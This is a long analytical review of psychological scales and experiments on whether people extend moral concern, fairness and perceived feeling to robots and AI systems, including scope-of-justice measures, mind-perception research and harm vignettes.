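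Wang and colleagues looked for the curve that best fit the relationship between the virtue and permissibility ratings. A cubic curve, which can bend twice, explained 50% to 55% of the variance, depending on the virtue. A straight line explained 43% to 49%, and the curves they classed as asymmetrical explained 35% to 43%. Because they count the cubic as symmetrical, they concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

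The shape of the curve doesn't establish this, because every cubic is symmetrical about the point where its bend changes direction, and praise and blame balance only if that point is morally neutral. A better argument is that Sparrow's hypothesis predicts a single bend, and allowing one improved the fit over a straight line by at most half a percentage point. The average virtue ratings don't support his hypothesis either, since they are about 3.1 at the worst level and 7.9 at the best, almost equally far from the midpoint of 5.5.

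The permissibility measure is a more serious problem because its alpha was only .288. That figure may understate its quality, since the measure correlated at .65 to .70 with the virtue ratings, which would be surprising if it were mostly noise. Still, the three statements clearly did not form a consistent scale. The experiment also included no stories about humans or animals, so it can't show whether people judge kindness to robots differently from kindness to beings that feel. Finally, it tested people's beliefs about virtue, whereas Sparrow's argument is about what virtue requires.

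### Four cases

If Sparrow is right about people's intuitions, many respondents should score higher on moral treatment than on scope of justice, because they can condemn cruelty to a machine without thinking it is owed anything. Scores on the two scales should also differ in four other cases.

Suppose an owner smashes her own robot at home, for fun. No one else loses property or is upset, so anyone who objects must think either that she wrongs the robot or that she is making herself crueller. Either objection is a reason to agree with the statement about physical damage, but only the first gives much reason to make sacrifices for robots. A respondent who worries only about the owner's character should therefore score higher on the moral-treatment scale than on the scope-of-justice scale.

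Almost anyone can condemn a stranger who kicks a delivery robot in the street, if only for indirect reasons, because the company may have to pay for repairs, a customer's dinner is late, and passers-by may be alarmed. Condemning the kick is therefore weak evidence of moral consideration for the robot. Respondents who picture this case when they read about physical damage will raise their moral-treatment scores without including the robot in their scope of justice.

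The six statements don't clearly cover deleting a companion chatbot. Deletion doesn't damage a body, and it is neither torture nor quite re-programming. If the chatbot were a moral patient, deletion might be the worst thing its user could do to it, but none of the statements mentions ending an AI's existence. A user who would pay for years to keep her chatbot running could agree that she would make sacrifices for an AI's well-being, yet reject the statements about consent and physical damage as irrelevant to chatbots. She could then score higher on scope of justice than on moral treatment.

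Of the statements on the two scales, the scope-of-justice statement about sharing the community's resources is the closest to a proposal for a public fund for the upkeep of AI systems. On the moral-treatment scale, only the statement about welfare is close to that proposal, and someone who thinks torturing robots is wrong can oppose the fund without contradicting themselves. People can also support the fund, or agree with the resources statement, without being concerned for the machines.

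Responses may also depend on how much personal sacrifice a statement involves. In the 2021 survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that respondents opposed torturing sentient AIs but were mostly unwilling to join a demonstration against their mistreatment. They were more willing to agree that governments and companies should fund research to protect sentient AIs. The sacrifice statement may therefore lower scores on the scope-of-justice scale, whereas disapproving of torture requires no sacrifice.

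Pauketat and colleagues report the correlation between the two scales only in the supplementary files. Because neither scale is perfectly consistent, their alphas imply that they would correlate at only about .88 to .90 even if they measured exactly the same attitude. A correlation near that level would suggest that the distinctions drawn here matter little for how respondents rank against one another. A correlation of .5 would mean that the scales share only a quarter of their variance.

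Scores on the two scales could correlate very highly and still differ in level. If every respondent scored two points higher on moral treatment than on scope of justice, the correlation would be perfect, even though all of them would be more willing to condemn mistreatment of an AI than to share anything with one. Researchers therefore also need to compare the average scores, though a difference may arise only because the statements on one scale are easier to agree with.

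## Other scales, and whether they measure one attitude

Psychologists have several other ways of measuring moral consideration for robots and AI. The choice of measure matters little if people who score high on one also score high on the others, but otherwise two studies of "moral consideration" may be about different things.

### Five alternatives

The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues published in 2016, measures the breadth of a person's moral circle. Respondents place entities in the inner circle of moral concern (3 points), in the outer circle (2), on the fringes (1) or outside the boundary (0), and the researcher adds up the points. Pauketat and Anthis used a version with 12 entities, including a refugee, a murderer, a chicken, an apple tree, robots and AIs. Someone who places robots and AIs outside the boundary can still score 30 out of 36, so the total is a poor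 measure of attitudes toward AI.

*Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots* (Banks and Bowman, 2023) bases its scale on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns. The scale has three statements for each of six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. All 18 appear in the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires about human-robot interaction, under the title *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)*. Some are close to the moral-treatment scale, such as the statement that a robot should be respected. People could agree with others without being concerned for the robot. For example, they might agree that a robot should be obeyed because it is directing traffic, or that it should "only be allowed to consume wholesome information" because they worry about what it will repeat to their children.

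Over three studies, Banks and Bowman found that the answers formed six factors, one for each concern. This gives some support to the idea that people can think a robot is owed care but not fairness, though the support is weakened by how alike the statements under each heading are. For example, two of the liberty statements are that the robot should be "programmed to be free" and "freed from control by others", and near-synonyms tend to form a factor whatever people think about robots. Banks and Bowman also found that people's views of what a robot deserves in a particular situation were distinct from their general view of robots. The two short scales, as Pauketat and colleagues use them, measure only general views.

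*The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale* (Mays, Cummings and Katz, 2024) focuses more on legal and political claims. Of the 30 statements in the scale's HRI Scale Database entry, 19 are about rights, including the rights to vote, sue and form trade unions. Five are about robots' responsibilities, and six are about whether it is acceptable to build robots with certain capabilities, such as thinking faster than humans. A factor analysis separated rights, responsibilities and capabilities.

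That result matters for the ambiguous fairness statement in the scope-of-justice scale. Answers about responsibilities, one of which is to behave with "integrity, honesty, and fairness", formed a different factor from answers about rights. So a respondent who thinks the fairness statement is about how robots should behave is probably expressing a different attitude from the one the scale is meant to measure.

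*Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* (Nomura, Kanda and Yamada, 2019) introduced the Moral Concern for Robots Scale, designed to measure whether people believe that a robot has moral standing, deserves moral care and merits protection. In an online survey of 200 people, the scores predicted respondents' intentions to behave prosocially. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) used a 30-statement version to measure concern for NAO, a humanoid robot with which participants played the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Every statement in that version began with "I would", so participants were describing their own conduct, which may have motives other than moral concern, such as not wanting to damage an expensive robot.

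Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2020) asked people about specific rights for AIs, such as protection from cruelty and the right to hold assets. Pauketat and Anthis used six of these items to measure policy support. The items are about what society should allow or forbid. As with the moral-treatment scale, a respondent's reasons can be indirect, even when they support a ban on cruelty.

The HRI Scale Database rates questionnaires by asking 13 yes-or-no questions about how they were developed. The Perceived Moral Patiency scale passes 12, failing only because its authors did not publish the factor loadings of all the items. The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale passes 11. It fails on the ratio of respondents to items and on whether the items match its definition, which mentions only attitudes to robots' entitlement to rights. The database's entry *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots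 (MCRS)* passes the 2019 scale on only five questions, partly because the paper neither defined the concept nor listed the items. This rating does not cover the fuller version published in 2025.

| Scale | Entity | Example | Testing | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Expansiveness Scale, 12-entity version | Humans, animals, plants, robots, AIs | Place "robots" in one of four circles | Alpha of .80; part of the 2022 factor analysis | No rating found |
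| Perceived Moral Patiency scale | A robot | "This robot should be treated as an equal." | Three studies; six factors | 92% |
| Moral Concern for Robots Scale, 2019 version | A robot | Items not listed in the paper | Survey of 200; scores predicted prosocial intentions | 38% |
| Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale | Robots in general | "Robots should be allowed to vote." | Three factors; agreement with related measures | 85% |
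| Rights items of Lima and colleagues, six-item version | Autonomous robots and AIs | "No cruel punishment or treatment should be inflicted on completely autonomous robots/AI." | Alpha of .89; part of the 2022 factor analysis | No rating found |

The percentages mostly reflect how thoroughly authors reported their work. For instance, the database records whether they reported a test of validity, but not how well the scale did on it.

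### The 2022 factor analysis

Pauketat and Anthis gave several measures to the same 283 Americans, so it is possible to check whether the answers are correlated. Their factor analysis covered 38 items: twelve about the minds of current and future AIs, two about the value of those AIs' feelings, twelve moral-circle placements, the three scope-of-justice statements, the six policy items, and three statements about activism, such as willingness to join an online campaign against discrimination towards robots and AIs.

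They compared models with one to six factors, using two common measures of fit. The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) compares a model with one in which the items are unrelated. Higher values mean a better fit, and researchers often look for at least .90. The root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far a model is from fitting the data, adjusted for the model's complexity. Lower values are better, and many researchers accept those up to about .08. The one-factor model fit poorly, with a TLI of .50 and an RMSEA of .139. The six-factor model fit best, with a TLI of .88 and an RMSEA of .069.

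| Factor | Answers that went with it |
|---|---|
| Practical Consideration | Scope of justice, activism, policy support, value of future AIs' feelings |
| Comfortable Expansion | Moral-circle placement of neighbours, people of a different religion, charity workers, refugees, murderers, chimpanzees and chickens |
| Novel Expansion | Moral-circle placement of apple trees, robots and AIs |
| Current Emotion | Emotions attributed to current AIs, value of current AIs' feelings |
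| Future Emotion | Emotions attributed to future AIs |
| Cognition Perception | Thinking and self-control attributed to current and future AIs |

The evidence for six factors is not very strong. Six was the largest number that Pauketat and Anthis tried, and the TLI is still slightly low. They also had only about seven respondents per item, below the HRI Scale Database's criterion of ten. However, a separate test that compares the data with random numbers also suggested six. Pauketat and Anthis then grouped the six factors, on conceptual grounds, into three broader dimensions: mind perception, psychological expansion and practical consideration. The three-factor model, with a TLI of .68, fitted much worse than the six-factor one.

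The three scope-of-justice statements belonged clearly to the Practical Consideration factor. Their loadings, which show how strongly each statement is tied to the factor, were .69, .71 and .72. The fairness statement's loading was similar to the other two, which is further evidence that few respondents misread it. The activism statements had the highest loadings, from .87 to 1.00, so the factor is at least as much about willingness to campaign for AIs as about fairness.

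The item about the value of future AIs' feelings loaded mainly with fairness and rights, while the same item about current AIs loaded mainly with whether they have emotions. Perhaps respondents assumed that future AIs would have feelings and judged how much those would matter, but considered whether current AIs have feelings at all. The split is only partial, because each item also had a loading of about a third on the other kind of factor.

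The correlations between whole measures show the same pattern. Here they are with the scope-of-justice scale scored for inclusion:

| Measure | Correlation with scope of justice |
|---|---|
| AI policy support | .81 |
| AI rights activism | .80 |
| Value of future AIs' feelings | .77 |
| Value of current AIs' feelings | .59 |
| Mind attributed to future AIs | .58 |
| Mind attributed to current AIs | .41 |
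| Moral expansiveness | .26 |

Scope of justice shares about 65% of its variance with policy support but only 7% with moral expansiveness, based on the squared correlations.

Only two of the 12 placements were about machines, so the .26 correlation is weak evidence that including AIs in the moral circle has little to do with including them in the scope of justice. It shows that people with wide moral circles in general, who care about refugees and chickens, are only slightly more likely to extend fairness to AIs. The placements of robots and AIs had loadings of .37 and .39 on Practical Consideration, almost the same as on Novel Expansion. Correlating those two placements alone with the scope-of-justice scale would be a much better test of Pauketat and colleagues' claim that belonging to the moral circle entails acceptance into the scope of justice.

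The question format may also explain some of the grouping. Respondents rated the scope-of-justice, activism and policy statements on agreement sliders, but sorted entities into circles for the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Format can't explain all of it, because the item about future AIs' feelings used a different slider, from "not at all" to "definitely", and still grouped with the agreement items.

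### One attitude or several?

Correlations of about .8 may arise because people have a single favourable or unfavourable attitude to AI that influences their answers to every question. They may also arise because people make separate judgements about fairness, rights and policy that are usually similar in how favourable they are, as someone's views on schools and hospitals often are.

Correcting for measurement error strengthens the case for a single attitude. Adjusting for the scales' imperfect alphas raises scope of justice's correlation with policy support from .81 to about .90, and its correlation with activism from .80 to about .87. Pauketat and Anthis also sorted their respondents into groups with similar answers and emotions. They settled on three groups, with 63 people high on nearly everything, 110 low, and 110 in between. They found no sizeable group that, for example, attributed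 rich minds to AIs but opposed rights for them. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because the method tends to produce groups ordered from low to high whenever measures are correlated. The number of groups was also unclear, since two was best by one statistical guide and eight by the other.

An experiment on misbehaviour also fits the single-attitude reading. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, adapted the six moral-treatment statements to chatbot assistants and human assistants. Participants read about an assistant that either deliberately installed malicious software at work, as an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software. The average rating for chatbots in general was 3.45 after the malicious story, compared with 3.82 after the neutral one. The more likely explanation is that participants thought worse of chatbots and their moral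 answers followed, since one bad chatbot is no reason to think that chatbots as a class are less capable of being wronged. The average for human assistants fell by about as much, from 5.89 to 5.53, so the effect isn't specific to attitudes to machines.

If the scales measure a single attitude, it isn't simply enthusiasm for technology. Once Pauketat and Anthis controlled for other attitudes, people who said they relate well to technology and machines were hardly more inclusive than others (coefficient .04). Feeling threatened by AI also barely predicted exclusion, although people who were generally against AI would presumably both fear it and deny it fairness.

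The activism measure also complicates the single-attitude reading. It originally had six statements, three of which were about opposing robots or protecting people from them, for example by signing a petition against robots' harmful behaviour. Pauketat and Anthis expected people who would campaign for AIs to reject these three, but the same people tended to support both kinds of action, so the researchers dropped the three statements. They suspect that respondents were confused. Alternatively, some people may be readier than others to sign petitions, or supporting robots' rights may be compatible with wanting protection from robots, just as people can support human rights and want protection from other people.

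The one-factor model fitted poorly, but it would have done so even if people had only one attitude to AI, because it also had to fit answers about neighbours and apple trees. It is more relevant that beliefs about AIs' cognition and emotions formed their own factors, since those items were also about AI. The most plausible view on present evidence is that scope of justice, activism and policy support mostly reflect one attitude, roughly how much moral support a person thinks AIs should get, and that beliefs about AI minds are related to it but separate.

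Researchers could test this view in several ways. They could run a factor analysis on only the statements about the moral claims of AIs, and compare a single factor with separate factors for fairness, treatment and policy. They could add questions about AI with no moral content, such as whether it is useful or fun to talk to, and see how much of the .8 remains among people who like AI equally. They could also word half the statements so that agreement counts against AIs, which would give a respondent who agrees with everything a middling score instead of a high one.

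Experiments would be even more decisive. Suppose participants learn that a robot can suffer but has no use for money or public resources. If they become more opposed to hurting it but no more willing to share resources with it, they are making at least two judgements. The first two experiments by Pauketat and colleagues can't separate the two short scales this way, because describing an AI as autonomous or sentient changed both scores by similar amounts.

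### How well tested are the short scales?

The scope-of-justice scale is well supported for a scale of only three statements. Its alpha for AI is about .9 in each study, the statements load together, and it correlates strongly with other measures of moral support for AIs. The Hungarian version for human groups also performed well as a dimension separate from threat and social distance. The AI version lacks good evidence that it measures fairness in particular. Its correlation of .81 with policy support suggests that it measures moral support for AIs in general, but casts doubt on whether it measures anything that policy items miss.

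There is less evidence about the moral-treatment scale, which began as a set of survey questions. In Manoli and colleagues' study, ratings averaged 5.70 for human assistants and 3.64 for chatbots. This was an easy test, since any useful scale of moral treatment would show a difference between the two. Manoli and colleagues also checked their measures of moral agency against an existing scale, and found correlations of about .65 for ratings of how likely an assistant was to act morally. They report no similar check for the six treatment statements, although Banks and Bowman's scale would have been suitable.

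Banks and Bowman, and Mays and colleagues, did more to develop and check their scales before relying on them. They described how they wrote the statements and removed weak ones, tested the factor structure, and compared scores with related measures. But their scales are long, and a researcher who also wants to measure mind perception, threat and policy views may not have room for 18 or 30 more statements. The scales also refer only to robots, and some of their statements don't fit chatbots well.

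Many researchers therefore still write their own short measures. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used four statements adapted from research on animals, including one that it would be wrong to let a robot die when people could avoid it, and reported an alpha of .89. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) used only two questions, about how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves, and reported an alpha of .88. These values show that respondents gave similar answers to similar questions, but not whether people who score high on one measure would also score high on another. Researchers could test that fairly cheaply by giving the same few hundred people the three scope-of-justice statements, the six treatment statements and Banks and Bowman's 18.

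## Perceived experience and sentience as grounds for moral concern

The correlation of .58 between mind attributed to future AIs and scope of justice suggests that beliefs about AI minds and moral support for AIs tend to go together, though they seem to be separate attitudes. A natural explanation is that people care about whatever they think can feel. If so, low scores on the two scales mostly reflect a belief that machines feel nothing, and people who gave up that belief would start to care how others treat machines.

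### A chatbot that says it is sad

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is about to delete it, and it replies that it is sad. The reply is an observable expression of emotion, but it does not show whether the chatbot is conscious, meaning that it has any subjective experience. Even a conscious chatbot might not be sentient, meaning capable of positive and negative experiences. A being that saw colours but was indifferent to everything would be conscious without being sentient. A sentient chatbot might still not be sad on this occasion, since it could have learned from human writing that people say "I am sad" at such moments.

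Research on mind perception is about what a user believes about a chatbot's mind, whether or not she is right. She attributes experience to the chatbot if she thinks it can feel sadness or pain, and agency if she thinks it can remember her, make plans and control what it says. Many users would probably attribute a good deal of agency to it and hardly any experience. Such a user may still call the chatbot "emotional" on a questionnaire because of how it writes, without believing that it feels anything.

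### Thirteen characters, two dimensions

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) introduced the division of perceived mind into experience and agency. The study compared 13 characters: seven living humans, including a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent; a frog, a dog and a chimpanzee; a dead woman; God; and Kismet, a robot built to interact socially.

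Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 visitors to a website. Visitors chose from 24 surveys, each on one topic. Eighteen were about mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and six were about personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters in each survey. In the survey on pain, for example, they rated whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel it.

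They averaged each character's ratings on each capacity and ran a form of factor analysis on the results. Two dimensions, experience and agency, explained 97% of the variance. Eleven capacities belonged mainly to experience, most strongly hunger, fear and pain. Seven belonged mainly to agency, most strongly self-control, morality and memory. Respondents saw God as having much agency but little experience. They placed Kismet between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency, but at about the level of the dead woman on experience.

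*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reproduces in full the description of Kismet, which mentioned that the robot communicates through facial expression and posture. This gave respondents a reason to attribute feeling to Kismet, but apparently they did not treat these signals as good evidence of it.

The two dimensions were related to different moral judgements. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at .85 with its perceived experience and .26 with its perceived agency. How much people thought the character would deserve punishment if it caused a death correlated at .22 with experience and .82 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that people link experience to being a moral patient and agency to being a moral agent.

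These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 13 characters. The harm question also asked respondents which character it would be more painful for them to harm, and a person may find it painful to harm a spaniel because she is fond of spaniels. More importantly for the two AI scales, the correlations compare characters rather than respondents. People are more reluctant to harm a baby than a robot and also think the baby feels more, but this does not show that someone who attributes more feeling to Kismet than her neighbour does will be more reluctant to harm it.

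### One dimension, two or three

Later researchers have disagreed about how many dimensions perceived mind has. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) argue for one in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*. In four studies, 270 students rated at least 40 entities, from bacteria and chairs to whales and the United Nations, on six to nine capacities. The researchers applied nine statistical methods for counting dimensions, and nearly all found only one, ranging from no mind to a highly developed mind.

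The 2007 results are closer to this than they look. The figures Gray and colleagues report, 88% of the variance for experience and 8% for agency, describe the dimensions before rotation, a step that redistributes the variance to make dimensions easier to interpret. Based on their published loadings, the two rotated dimensions account for about 48% each. The 88% therefore reflects something like overall mind, and in the four later studies a single dimension explained 80% to 85%. Much of the disagreement, then, is about whether a small second dimension is worth keeping. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that they used few capacities and that a longer list might have changed the structure.

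A longer list has produced three dimensions, which Stanford News' *Stanford scholars probe how Americans think about mental life* describes as body (sensations such as hunger and pain), heart (social emotions such as guilt and pride) and mind (perception and thought, such as vision and memory). On this model, the 2007 dimension of experience combines body and heart, which a respondent could separate in an AI if she thought that a machine might one day feel pride but never hunger. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a 2025 paper on how American adults think about children's minds, identified still more factors, but bodily sensation separated from cognition and control in every factor solution examined.

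Consciousness loads on both of the original dimensions, experience and agency. In 2007 its loadings were .71 on experience and .69 on agency. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, a 2023 study, found the same two dimensions, but consciousness loaded slightly more on agency (.44) than on experience (.39). Asking people whether an AI is "conscious" is therefore a poor way to find out whether they think it can feel.

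The number of dimensions found also depends on which entities people rate. People see adults as having every mental capacity and rocks as having none, so a list with many of both will tend to produce one strong dimension. A single dimension describes AIs poorly because people think they are much better at thinking than at feeling. Averaging the two would hide the difference that matters most here, so it makes sense for research on AI to measure them separately.

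### Six items for robots

Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, did this with a short scale. Respondents rate a robot from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much") on six capacities:

- for emotion, the capacity to experience emotions, to have feelings and to be emotional;
- for cognition, the capacity to exercise self-control, to think analytically and to be rational.

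The researcher averages each set of three. In their first study, Wang and Krumhuber gave descriptions of four robots to 151 people in London libraries and cafés. Some read that the robots had a social job, such as keeping lonely people company. Others read that the robots had an economic job, such as selling goods, and the rest read nothing about a job.

| Robot's function | Emotion | Cognition |
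|---|---|---|
| Social | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Economic | 13.5 | 68.5 |
| Not mentioned | 11.6 | 64.6 |

Giving the robots a social job roughly doubled their perceived emotion but left their perceived cognition almost unchanged. This suggests that respondents did not judge robots only by how much mind they seemed to have overall.

The three emotion items are consistent with one another (alphas of at least .89), but they mean nearly the same thing. They are also narrower than experience in the 2007 sense, because they leave out pain, pleasure and hunger. Someone who thought a robot could feel pain but had no emotions might give it a score near zero, even though her own view implies that it is sentient.

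### The argument from feeling

The natural explanation of why people exclude AIs can be set out as an argument about what people believe:

1. People count an entity as a moral patient only if they think that others can harm it.
2. People think that others can harm an entity only if they think it can feel.
3. People think that AIs cannot feel.
4. Therefore, people do not count AIs as moral patients.

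The conclusion follows from the premises, so if it is false, at least one premise is false. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* provides the best evidence on both the third premise and the conclusion. In the study, 975 American adults, who resembled the national population in age, sex and ethnicity, each rated a random half of 26 entities. Fourteen of the entities were AIs, and the other 12 ranged from a plate to an adult human. For each entity, participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description, rated from 0 to 100 how capable it was of experiencing pain and pleasure, and answered the two questions about harm and moral concern that make up the measure of moral patiency.

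The data support the third premise as a claim about averages. The AIs' average experience ratings ranged from 4.86 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 16.87 for Jennie, a robot puppy. ChatGPT's rating did not differ significantly from a rock's, and even Jennie's was far below an ant's. The premise isn't true of everyone, since a minority of Americans tell pollsters that some AIs are already sentient.

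Moral patiency ranged from 18.41 for the Roomba to 35.92 for Jennie, so every AI scored higher on moral patiency than any AI scored on experience. This comparison overstates the difference, because the questions differ and participants gave even a rock 11.74 for moral patiency. The lowest experience rating of any entity was 3.64, for a plate, so the rock's moral patiency exceeded its experience rating by at most about 8 points. The gap was 13.6 points for the Roomba and 19.1 for Jennie. The AIs therefore received some moral concern beyond what participants gave to an object with no mind, but all 14 scored below the ant, and the Roomba's moral patiency did not differ significantly from a hard drive's.

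### What people mean by harm

The ratings of a river show where the argument goes wrong. Participants thought a river had almost no capacity to feel, but they rated it higher in moral patiency than any AI. If "harm" includes any kind of damage, people evidently think a river can be harmed, and the second premise is false. If "harm" means causing suffering, the second premise is true by definition, but the first is doubtful, because participants extended moral concern to something they thought had almost no capacity to suffer. The argument seems convincing partly because people can easily switch between the two meanings without noticing.

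A defender could reply that people care about rivers for the sake of the fish and towns that depend on them, which isn't moral consideration for the river itself. That may well be true, but the same reasoning weakens the evidence that anyone is concerned for AIs themselves. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency all have bodies. One is a self-driving Tesla, which few people would expect to suffer but which is expensive to damage and dangerous to tamper with. The researchers concluded from a supplementary analysis that concern for owners and developers was unlikely to explain their findings, but they recommended measuring it directly.

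A more modest version of the argument is that the more feeling people see in an AI, the more moral concern they have for it. The study supports this. Among the 14 AIs, a 10-point difference in perceived experience was associated with a 4.3-point difference in moral patiency when agency was held constant, while the same difference in agency was associated with only 2.0 points.

Even so, experience and agency together explained only 18% of the variance in moral patiency. The model predicts a rating of about 17 for an AI with no perceived mind and about 29 for Jennie, a robot puppy whose actual average was 7 points higher. Something else about Jennie, perhaps how lifelike the robot looks, also seems to matter.

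In their last study, Wang and Krumhuber asked 110 people to imagine that one of four robots had to receive an electromagnetic shock, and to rate how willing they were to sacrifice each one. The more pain and sadness participants thought a robot would feel, the less willing they were to sacrifice it. The correlation was −.33, which amounts to 11% of the variance. Participants were least willing to sacrifice a robot of high social value, which they also thought would feel the most.

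But participants were also less willing to sacrifice a robot of high economic value than one of low economic value (averages of 3.60 and 5.45 on a scale up to 7), although they thought the two would feel about equally little. Most people would rather not destroy useful equipment, so, as with Opotow's beetle, the robot's usefulness protected it for reasons that had little to do with its standing as a moral patient.

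### Describing what an AI does

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* uses a conjoint experiment to compare many possible influences on moral concern at once. Participants in such an experiment choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary at random, and the researcher works out how much each feature affects the choices. In this one, 1,163 Americans each read 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and decided which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The experiment covered 11 features, but each participant saw only seven, to keep the task manageable.

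The effects below are in percentage points. For example, participants were 22.1 points more likely to choose an AI that expressed emotions "to a great extent" than one that expressed them "not at all", averaged over the other features.

| Feature | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | Great extent v. not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | Great extent v. not at all | 22.1 |
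| Recognises emotions | Great extent v. not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | Great extent v. not at all | 17.6 |
| Body | Human-like v. none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | Great extent v. not at all | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | Great extent v. not at all | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | Great extent v. not at all | 10.6 |
| Complexity of program | Great extent v. not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | Great extent v. somewhat | 8.4 |
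| Purpose | Social companionship v. other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |

Intelligence matters more than its place in the table suggests, because it had no "not at all" level and its effect covers only the step from "somewhat" to "a great extent". For recognising emotions, that same step added 7.5 points.

The researchers worded every description in terms of behaviour, writing that an AI "expresses emotions" but never that it feels them. They chose this wording because participants who think an AI could never have feelings might reject a description that asserted otherwise. People who think feelings are possible can still infer them, and everyone else can respond to the behaviour.

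The 22.1-point effect has more than one possible interpretation. Some participants may have taken emotional expression as a sign that the AI could suffer, while others may simply have preferred an expressive machine to a cold one. The experiment did not measure how much feeling participants attributed to each AI, so it can't separate the two groups.

The ranking fits poorly with the view that moral concern depends mainly on perceived feeling. Acting on moral judgements came first and recognising emotions third, and both capacities belonged to agency in the 2007 survey. Trying to avoid damage, which looks more like a reaction to pain, had only about half the effect of moral judgement. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as threatening and grant them concern only if they show good intentions. This is plausible, although perceived threat barely predicted exclusion from the scope of justice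 in the 2022 survey. Alternatively, participants may have been unable to imagine a being that understands right and wrong, or recognises sadness in others, without having some feelings of its own.

The experiment also forced participants to choose one of the two beings, even if they thought it was fine to harm either. The effects therefore show which features make an AI a better candidate for concern than the other being, but not whether participants cared about either.

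### When the treatment changes the mind

Moral concern may also lead people to perceive feeling in an entity. According to the theory of dyadic morality, people understand a moral act as involving an agent who helps or harms and a patient who benefits or suffers. When an act looks cruel but has no obvious sufferer, they tend to attribute pain to the victim. In earlier experiments, Ward and colleagues found that people attributed more capacity for pain to a robot when someone harmed it than when someone treated it properly.

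In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) tested whether kindness has a similar effect. They asked 129 people, recruited mostly through acquaintances, to imagine that a relative's household robot had broken down. Depending on the version of the story, either the participant or the relative then repaired the robot or only moved it to the next room.

Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than did those who imagined moving it. They also attributed more moral rights to it and were more reluctant to throw it away, though no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Repair by the relative had no significant effect on any of these measures.

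The robot works again at the end of the repair story but is still broken at the end of the other, and this difference might affect how much mind people see in it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robot also worked again after the relative's repair. However, people may dislike throwing away something they have just put effort into repairing, so reluctance to discard the robot is weaker evidence of moral concern than the answers about its rights.

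Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, tested the idea, drawn from Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, that moral standing grows out of interaction. They found that interacting with AI-generated art had no significant effect on the moral standing people attributed to the system that made it. But looking at pictures is a limited form of interaction, so the result is weak evidence about how people regard a chatbot they have talked to every evening for a year.

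### A robot called George

The most informative experiments on harm are the two in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which had 429 and 677 participants. All participants read about a Dr Richardson who regularly either oiled the circuits of a robot called George or stabbed a scalpel into its sensors. Separately, the text described George as either able to detect and show emotions or having no emotional abilities.

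Participants mostly denied that George could feel pain, but they denied it less firmly when Dr Richardson stabbed him. In the second experiment, the stabbing raised the average pain rating from 2.14 to 2.73 for the emotional George and from 1.34 to 1.57 for the unemotional George, on a scale from 1 to 7. George's ability to show emotions affected perceived pain much more than being stabbed did.

Wieringa and colleagues then looked at the rest of George's perceived mind, including his capacity for joy, fear and planning. Being stabbed had two opposed effects on it:

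| Effect of harm on perceived mind (scale of 1 to 7) | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through perceived pain | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Direct, with perceived pain held constant | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The indirect effect is positive because participants who read about the stabbing saw more pain in George, and people who see more pain also tend to see more mind in general. The direct effect is negative, meaning that among participants who attributed equal pain to George, those who read about the stabbing attributed less of the other mental capacities to him. The two effects nearly cancel out. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people see George as a sufferer but also dehumanise him, denying him a mind to justify what happened. Alternatively, they suggest, an automatic response to a victim competes with the later thought that George is only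 a machine.

The stabbing may instead have raised perceived pain and nothing else, without leading participants to dehumanise George. The direct effect is the total effect minus the indirect effect, and the total is close to zero. Since pain and the other capacities usually go together, the statistical model predicts that the others will rise too, and when they don't, the shortfall appears as a negative direct effect. The results are consistent with both explanations, because Wieringa and colleagues assigned the stabbing at random but could not assign the belief that George feels pain.

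The same experiments also bear on the original explanation, that perceived feeling leads to concern. If that is right, participants should have thought it worse to stab George when he was described as emotional, since that description clearly raised his perceived pain. Their judgements leaned that way, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .08 in both experiments). Perhaps they objected to the stabbing mainly indirectly, because of what it revealed about Dr Richardson, whom they also judged to be a less caring person in general.

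### Reading the correlation

A correlation between perceived mind and moral concern has several possible explanations. A person may care about AIs because she thinks they can feel, or she may think they can feel because she already cares about one or has seen someone abuse it. Not wanting to care can also lead people to deny that something has a mind. Wieringa and colleagues cite evidence that many people deny minds to the animals they eat, and someone who doesn't want to owe her chatbot anything has a similar motive to decide that it feels nothing. A general fondness for AI may also increase both perceived mind and moral concern, without either causing the other.

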